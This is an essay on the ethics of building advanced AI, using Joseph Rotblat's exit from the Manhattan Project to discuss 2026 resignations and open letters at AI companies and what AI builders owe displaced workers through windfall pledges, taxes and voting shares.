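The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, in early 1944. He had the same kind of reason as today's careful builders. He feared that Germany would make a bomb first, and thought the Allies needed one to deter Hitler from using his. Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up their project, so his reason for being there no longer applied, and he left. In a 1985 memoir he recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, say that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

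Rotblat is usually described as the only scientist to have left the project on grounds of conscience. Many of his colleagues had joined for the same reason he had. By his account, some stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work, others because they thought arguments about its use could wait, and a few because they feared for their careers. His departure had no visible effect on the bomb, which the United States used the following August. The effects of his leaving came much later, through the Pugwash conferences, where he spent decades bringing together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss disarmament. He and the conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

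His example offers a useful test for people who build AI because they think others would build it worse. They should be able to say what would make that reason no longer apply, such as an enforceable agreement between governments or evidence that their company was no safer than its rivals. If nothing could make them leave, fear of what others would do is probably not their real reason for staying.

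The test is harder to apply to AI than to the bomb. Germany either had a bomb project or did not, and Rotblat could find out which. Today's builders have several rivals, all of which really are developing AI, so their reason for staying may never disappear as his did.

### Coxon's resignation

Coxon had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he thought more cautious. He said that many people at OpenAI had not fully taken in what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He concluded that no company could responsibly build AI more capable than people unless governments intervened or the companies slowed down together.

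Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any shares in the company, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. This makes it hard to accuse him of talking up Anthropic for profit, although he still owned shares in OpenAI. He said he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep ahead. His complaint was about where the AI race was leading, so it does not show that Anthropic had broken its own rules.

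His post had more than 115 million views within days. Hubinger and Marks publicly confirmed parts of it, and both stayed at Anthropic. Marks said companies carry on because of commercial pressure as well as fear of less responsible competitors, which is more candid than the usual safer-builder defence.

It is difficult to tell what the resignation changed. Soon afterwards Altman said it would be inadvisable for OpenAI to go public in 2026, mainly because of growing concern about safety. *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026), an article in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, leaves open whether Coxon caused the delay or only prompted OpenAI to announce one it had already planned. Amodei published his call for a slower pace four days after the post, but the reasons he gave were how fast AI had begun to improve itself and the attack on Hugging Face. In October, thezvi,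 in *The Curve Bends You*, credited Coxon and the attack with rousing laboratory staff, the public and politicians. Meanwhile, OpenAI had begun training a more powerful model in late August, and both companies went on developing new ones. Coxon therefore seems to have affected the public debate much more than the companies' work.

Other resignations have attracted far less notice. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who had led the study of how people rely on Claude, left Anthropic with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he did not say exactly why he was leaving. Coxon made a specific accusation, and two of his former colleagues backed it while still in their jobs, which probably helps explain why so many more people listened to him.

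### Those who signed and stayed

*Pacing the Frontier*, the open letter that O'Callahan signed, appeared in late July 2026, six weeks before Coxon resigned. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the first signatories included Amodei and two of his co-founders. Fortune (2026) quotes the signatories' view that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of progress across the industry. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

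A signatory who carried on working was therefore not breaking her word. She could believe both that AI was moving too fast and that stopping alone would achieve nothing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position in the same way. But she also gave up very little by signing. People would have been much more reluctant to sign a letter promising to stop certain work once enough colleagues at rival companies had done the same, but governments would have found such a promise from 1,300 people much harder to ignore.

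The letter helped put a slowdown on the agenda. Amodei used the phrase as the title of his essay, and described his plan as a way to pace the frontier. The plan starts with the embedded evaluators, continues with common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, and ends with an attempt to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Altman promised to match the first step. The later steps need governments, but Trump ruled out a slowdown. China condemned the proposal as a "Cold War playbook", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

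People who want laboratory staff to quit say that those who stay give the companies their skill and reputation. The usual reply is that if everyone who worries leaves, only people who don't worry will remain. Both points are right, and which matters more depends on the job. If a security engineer leaves, a dangerous model may become easier to steal. If a researcher who makes models more capable leaves, the company loses her caution, but it may have had little effect on her work.

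Wiblin argues that staff have influence because companies are afraid of losing them. The threat of resignation works only if people sometimes carry it out, so those who leave may strengthen the position of those who stay. Objecting from inside can be risky, however. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026, and Wiblin thinks the reasons it first gave them were pretexts. OpenAI said there had been a more serious breach of trust but didn't say exactly what it was. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* warns laboratory staff that their influence "may disappear soon". If AI took over their work, they could lose their bargaining power for the same reason as everyone else.

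### What builders owe to people they displace

Even a builder with a good defence may owe something to the people her work leaves worse off. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker in a blizzard who breaks into a locked cabin and burns the owner's furniture to stay alive. The hiker did nothing wrong, but he should pay for the furniture. Likewise, even if careful builders were right to build AI, or the cures were worth the disruption, it would not follow that displaced workers should bear the losses.

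The comparison has a weak point, because the owner had a right to his furniture, while no one has a right to keep their customers. But as with Mill's disappointed candidates, that objection holds only while the losers can compete elsewhere. If they could not, the builders would have grown rich by leaving them with nothing to sell.

How much the builders of AI would owe depends on what they are responsible for. Suppose a clerk of 50 earns $40,000 a year and expects to work until she is 65. An AI system replaces her, and she finds no other job. Without that system, a rival would have sold her employer a similar one two years later. If the company that built the first system owes her only for the difference it made, the loss that counts is two years' pay, or $80,000. If it owes her for its part in what happened, the loss that counts is fifteen years' pay, or $600,000, and her employer and the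 government should probably bear some of it.

No court could work this out for every clerk, which is one reason to share the profits instead. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies commit in advance to giving away a large part of any profits so enormous that only a transformative breakthrough could produce them. Making this promise early costs a company little, because it may never earn that much.

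The sums could be smaller than they sound. Suppose the world economy produces $120 trillion a year, and a company has promised half of any profit above 1% of that, or $1.2 trillion. If it makes a profit of $3 trillion, far more than any company has ever made in a year, it gives away half of the remaining $1.8 trillion, which is $900 billion. Divided among 8 billion people, that is about $112 each. Divided among 100 million displaced workers, it is $9,000 each, which would help but would not replace a clerk's salary.

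Promises about profits can weaken too. In 2019 OpenAI limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment and said that any excess would go to the non-profit that controlled it. It removed the limit when it restructured in 2025, leaving the non-profit with a stake of about 26%. That stake could pay for a great deal, but displaced workers have no claim on it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's co-founders had all pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. This is generous, but the donors choose which causes to fund, and people who have lost their jobs have no right to the money.

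Taxes are more dependable because a government can enforce them, and builders can use their influence to support them. In the same essay, Amodei argued for progressive taxation to address the inequality that AI might cause. But a tax in one country would mostly help people in that country. If an American company's system replaces the call-centre worker in Manila, American taxpayers may never pay her anything. She would have a better chance under a promise like the windfall clause, if it covered workers abroad and the company kept it.

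### Whether payment can repair lost influence

A secure payment can replace most of a lost income, but influence is harder to replace. Suppose 50,000 clerks at an insurance company could stop its business by going on strike. The company automates their work and agrees to pay them their full salaries for life. If it halves the payments five years later, they have no work to withhold and would have to rely on a court to enforce the agreement.

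Shares would give the clerks more influence than payments do, if the shares carried votes. With 20% of the votes, the clerks could question the directors and perhaps choose one, though the other owners could still outvote them. To keep that influence, they would have to keep the shares. In the early 1990s the Russian government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people needed money and sold theirs cheaply, and much of the ownership soon passed to managers and a few wealthy investors. A trust that held the workers' shares and could not sell them would avoid this, but the workers would then depend on the people who ran the trust.

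Influence over a company also differs from influence over a government. Payments would restore some political influence, especially if people pooled them, because money can pay for campaigns, newspapers and lawyers. But when a government needed its citizens' work, it had a reason to listen to all of them, including those who never joined a campaign, and payments would not restore that reason.

Amends for lost influence therefore have to come mostly in advance, in a form that neither the builders nor a later government can easily take back, such as voting shares in a protected trust or a constitutional right to an income. People can win these things while institutions still need them. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow, tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings*. If he is right, a builder who plans to make amends after the jobs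 have gone may find that the people she owes no longer have the power to make anyone compensate them.
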